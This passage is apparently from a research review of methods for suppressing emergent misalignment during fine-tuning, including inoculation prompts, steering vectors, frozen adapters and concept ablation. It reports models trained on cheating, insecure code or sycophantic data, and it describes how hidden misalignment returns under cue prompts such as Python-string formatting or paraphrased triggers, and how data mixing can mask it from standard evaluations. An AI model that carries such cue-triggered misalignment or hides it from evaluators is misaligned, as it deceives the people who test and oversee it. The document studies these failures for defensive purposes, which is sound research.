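Misalignment returns less often when the prompt accounts more fully for the training answers. Dubiński's team had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. The model would have had almost nothing to learn from the unfiltered answers, so the researchers removed every answer containing a word that begins with "a". When they restored the prompt after training, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect.

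Misaligned answers were also less common when the model that wrote the training data reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the restored prompt after training on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when the training data included Qwen's reasoning, and 6.3% when Qwen reasoned but the researchers deleted the reasoning. The reasoning may explain why a wrong answer is appropriate and so work like a longer inoculation prompt.

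This may partly explain why inoculation prompting has done well in production. Anthropic has reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before writing its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues note that those tests left out the training prompt, so they don't show whether including it would bring the misalignment back.

#### Cues without any inoculation

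Conditional learning can happen without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model looked safe on the usual questions, with under 0.4% of its answers misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% with a system prompt to format its answer as a Python string. After training on another mixture, in which only the fish recipes were poisonous, questions about the sea also raised the rate, though by less.

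This matters wherever the intervention is applied, because neither a vector nor a logit bias removes such features from the text. Grant's steered model is probably an example, because most of its remaining malice depended on the training system prompt.

#### Narrowing the trigger

Two groups have tried to fix inoculation prompting without changing where it is applied. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues argue that the problem is giving every example the same prompt, so that no example shows what the model should do without it. They keep the inoculation prompt on examples that contain the unwanted trait, or might, and use a variety of other prompts on examples that are clearly clean. Some of these prompts are neutral, and others are negated versions of the inoculation prompt.

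The training data included a pool of clean examples equal to 5% of the training set, repeated until it filled 25% of the training positions. Averaged over five set-ups, this was enough that prompts that did not request the unwanted trait elicited it no more often than in a model trained only on clean data, and the model kept more of the wanted trait. When the data is sorted incorrectly, leaving the inoculation prompt off a bad example brings the unwanted trait back, while adding it to a clean example does little harm. The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the unwanted trait, by design.

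Gautam and Shah try to remove that remaining trigger. They sample about 200 answers from the inoculated model without its prompt, then train it to give the same answers with the prompt restored. In three models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, restoring the prompt had produced 28.9–40.4% misaligned answers, and one short pass of this training brought that close to zero. Training on the same number of ordinary examples helped only partly. Gautam and Shah's training also removed most of the effect of paraphrases and indirect personas, though with the medical and financial data, a blunt request to be malicious still had some effect.

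### What the site predicts

The rule about weights before and after the site predicts different results in the third test for prompts, vectors and constant logit biases. Every layer can learn to treat a prompt as a cue, and any user can type it again. The layers after a vector can also learn to depend on it, but users can't add the vector by typing. Text that moves the activations in the same direction could still act as a partial cue, and a request for the trait is the obvious candidate. A constant logit bias can't become a cue, so restoring one should shift the trained model's word scores just as it would any other model's.

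Testing this takes some care, because a request for malice makes many models more malicious whatever their training. Riché and colleagues suggest subtracting that effect. If T is how often a model shows the trait, the strength of a trigger is

[T(cue, trained) − T(neutral, trained)] − [T(cue, original) − T(neutral, original)]

For example, if a cue raises misaligned answers from 2% to 30% in the trained model and from 0% to 5% in the original, the strength is (30 − 2) − (5 − 0) = 23 percentage points.

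#### Prompts against vectors

The most direct check is an informal comparison of prompting and preventative steering, posted online in 2026, with results averaged over three training runs. It covers sycophancy on maths problems (Gemma 2B Instruct), deliberately wrong trivia answers (Qwen3-32B), cheating at simple tasks (Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct), and maths answers in a mixture of two or three languages (the same Mistral model). In the trivia and cheating settings, the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment.

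| Setting | Suppressing the trait | Return under the training prompt | Reversing the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | vector better | less with the vector | vector works, prompt fails |
| Wrong trivia | both reach 0% | less with the vector | both fail |
| Cheating | both reach 0% | about equal | vector works, prompt fails |
| Languages | vector better | less with the vector | vector works, prompt fails |

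The last column covers attempts to strengthen a trait, either by subtracting its vector during training or by telling the model in the training prompt not to show it. As the overshoot argument predicts, subtracting the vector left the model with more of the trait in three of the four settings. Negated prompts did badly, and "never speak Spanish" left the model speaking less Spanish. It is hard to see how a prompt could strengthen a trait this way, because mentioning the trait to forbid it may still evoke it, and the prompt's fixed wording is a cue whether it requests the trait or forbids it.

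Vectors also combine more predictably than prompts. With three languages in the data, adding two language vectors during training suppressed those two languages but not the third. Adding the Spanish vector and subtracting a tenth of the German vector suppressed Spanish and left French and German about equal. Combined prompts had weaker effects, and failed when one part was a negation.

The third column fits the prediction, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A steered model has never seen the inoculation prompt, so the prompt is a weaker cue for it. The equivalent test for a steered model is to restore the vector. When the experimenters did this in the two misalignment settings, the steered models produced little misalignment. But the vector also produced little in the original model, so training had little to amplify. Later layers could also learn to respond less to a vector, as Bhalla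 and colleagues' refusal experiments suggest.

For a logit bias, nobody seems to have run the test at all.

#### Eight questions

A commenter raised a more basic objection to the two misalignment settings. Without any protection, only 2.6% of answers were misaligned for the wrong trivia and 1.4% for the cheating data, so a fall to 0% is a small change. It was also measured on just eight test questions. If one question drew misaligned answers 11% of the time and the other seven never did, the average would be 1.4%. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions would give a more precise rate for that one question, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds for other questions.

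*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) makes the same criticism of the original work on emergent misalignment, which used the same number of questions. The commenter also asked whether prompted models might have become worse at following instructions, which would change how they respond to a restored prompt.

I therefore put little weight on the two rows about misalignment. The sycophancy and language results don't depend on the eight questions and are better evidence that vectors suppress traits well. For sycophancy, though, a vector built from prompts close to the training task did better than inoculation prompting, while one built from more general prompts did worse.

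### Frozen adapters

Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters are another check on the rule. The weights could learn to depend on the frozen adapter nearly as easily as on a prompt, but no text can restore the adapter once the trainer has discarded it.

The team searched for triggers in three set-ups, using system prompts that should not call for the trait. These prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, reused its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought back the unwanted trait in models trained with inoculation prompts. The team found no new triggers in models trained with the basic frozen adapter. They also had an AI auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several models in two of the set-ups, then tested all of these models on the most harmful prompts it found. These prompts did not make the adapter-trained models significantly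 more misaligned than the original model. The researchers reasonably call this weak evidence, since an auditor can miss harmful prompts.

The result of the third test may depend mostly on whether a later input can imitate the cue, rather than on how many layers received it. Direct requests for the trait could still elicit it after every kind of training, including (more weakly) training on clean data, perhaps because fine-tuning reduces a model's tendency to refuse.

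#### Suppressing one trait and keeping the other

The first two tests pull against each other. Across nine set-ups and five model families, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than prompting or steering did. The researchers therefore built a version with a gate that learns how much of the frozen adapter to apply for each token x:

B₀(g(x) ⊙ A₀x), where g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

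Here σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. This gate resembles the learned factor that set how much weight Clark and colleagues' main model gave the biased one. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. A third version also scales down the trainable adapter wherever the frozen one is active. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected training did and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as steering did, but several triggers reappeared.

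On average, no other method in the comparison did better than the adapter on both traits at once, but the confidence intervals are wide and the ranking changed a lot between set-ups. For emergent misalignment, the intervals within each set-up are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if 480 answers to 48 questions were independent. The misalignment comparison also favoured prompting and steering, because the team used the best of three variants for each of them in each set-up but used the first adapter they made.

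Controls show that the adapter has to be trained on the right trait. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as no protection, much like Grant's random vector. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait weakened both traits somewhat. This looks like conditional learning, with the adapter as the cue.

#### Traits that no prompt can elicit

An inoculation prompt doesn't explain the behavior in the training data if the model can't or won't do what the prompt asks. The researchers tested three such cases, including hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it and sycophancy in a base model that follows instructions poorly.

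The third was a cipher the model had never seen. It shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The training answers were in enciphered French, and the aim was to teach French without the cipher. With a frozen adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to answer in ordinary French, although it had seen no plain French in training. The inoculation prompt failed, even though it described the cipher in full.

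Steering did well in two of the three cases. Building its vectors required relaxing the usual rule that the "trait" answers must clearly show the trait, because so few did. Putting the trait into weights has an advantage here, since it requires only examples of the trait. The difference is also the clearest case in which where the intervention is applied determines what a trainer can suppress at all.

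### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach to steering. During training, it deletes the part of the activations that represents the unwanted trait:

h → h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted subspace. After the deletion, the next layer receives nothing along these directions, so it can't learn to use them. Because the deletion is part of the forward pass, the backward pass deletes the same part of the error signal, and earlier layers get no signal to produce more or less of them.

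The main difference from steering is that deletion gives the model no signal to produce less activation along the deleted directions. Steering does give that signal, and can overshoot. If other changes to the shared weights move the activations along the deleted directions, training doesn't correct the movement, and it becomes visible once the trainer stops deleting. Similarly, Grant and colleagues found that removing only the gradient along the malice direction prevented almost none of the malice.

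Across the nine set-ups, concept ablation did worse on average than the best versions of the frozen adapter. However, Riché and colleagues had changed how concept ablation finds its directions, partly to make the comparison fairer. The original method compares a model before and after fine-tuning on the real data, while their version compares the model with and without the frozen adapter. The result therefore isn't clear evidence of how the original method would perform.

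Penalising internal features is a milder form of the same idea. *BLOCK-EM* reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the training task, but some of the misalignment returned with longer training.

### What steering costs

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two tests, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four kinds of bad data. Each figure in the table is the percentage of misaligned answers from one training run. The vector's strength was 5.

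| Training data | General questions: unprotected | With vector | With prompt | Same field: unprotected | With vector | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 |

Steering almost eliminated misalignment on general questions but, except on the coding data, it also blocked much of the narrow behaviour. The prompt had a smaller effect on both. This loss matters only if the narrow behaviour is useful. Few people want a model that gives bad legal advice, but the researchers use it to stand for narrow tasks that a customer might legitimately want. They found no such loss on harmless tasks. A steered model learned algebra with swapped operator meanings about as well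 as an unprotected one, and answered 48.8% of questions in Faroese correctly, against 41.6% for the unprotected model.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing carefully chosen harmless examples into the training data, at about 5%. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average and kept the narrow behaviour. But Dubiński's team found that data mixing can hide misalignment until a cue triggers it, so this method would need to be tested for that before anyone relied on it.

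#### Reinforcement learning

Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Kaczér's team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems and tested it on 100 new ones, averaging over three runs:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With a malice vector, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| With a malice vector, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 91.0% |

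At strength 1, the model gained nothing from training, and at strength 5 it ended up much worse than it started. The experiments don't isolate the reason, but I suspect it is that the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. It writes them with the vector in place, so it may learn to solve problems in a state it never enters once the vector is removed. In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed, so the vector changes only how the model learns from it.

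Prompts carry the same risk, since a model asked to cheat may explore more ways of cheating. It didn't show up here, but malice has little to do with the answer in this task. This may be the most important practical difference between the two sites, though the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

#### New facts without more hallucination

Steering did better on a problem developers often face. Teaching a model new facts can also teach it to state things it doesn't know, because new facts and invented ones are both unfamiliar to the model. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post by the team that introduced the method, describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased 20 ways.

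Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also raised hallucination. Adding a hallucination vector to every layer during training kept hallucination at its original level, and accuracy reached 79%. Subtracting the vector after training instead, strongly enough to have the same effect on hallucination, cut accuracy to 37%.

That result is surprisingly good, since Grant's team and Tang's team both found steering weak on this trait. The main reason is probably that those teams trained on answers full of made-up claims, while this dataset contained only true statements and pushed the model toward hallucination as a side effect. Steering every layer instead of one may also have helped.

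The team also steered while training on ordinary medical answers, which don't teach any bad trait. Flattery and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, and general knowledge barely changed. Overshoot predicts this result for data that contains little of the trait.

#### Changed refusals

A vector can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on hallucination data and measured how often they complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks. Compared with training without steering, applying the hallucination vector at strength 3 lowered the compliance rate from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The vector did far less to prevent hallucination itself, which stayed at 70% or higher.

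That side effect is welcome, but flattery vectors produced it less reliably. In Llama, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell slightly. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench compliance didn't change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both the increases and the decreases in compliance.
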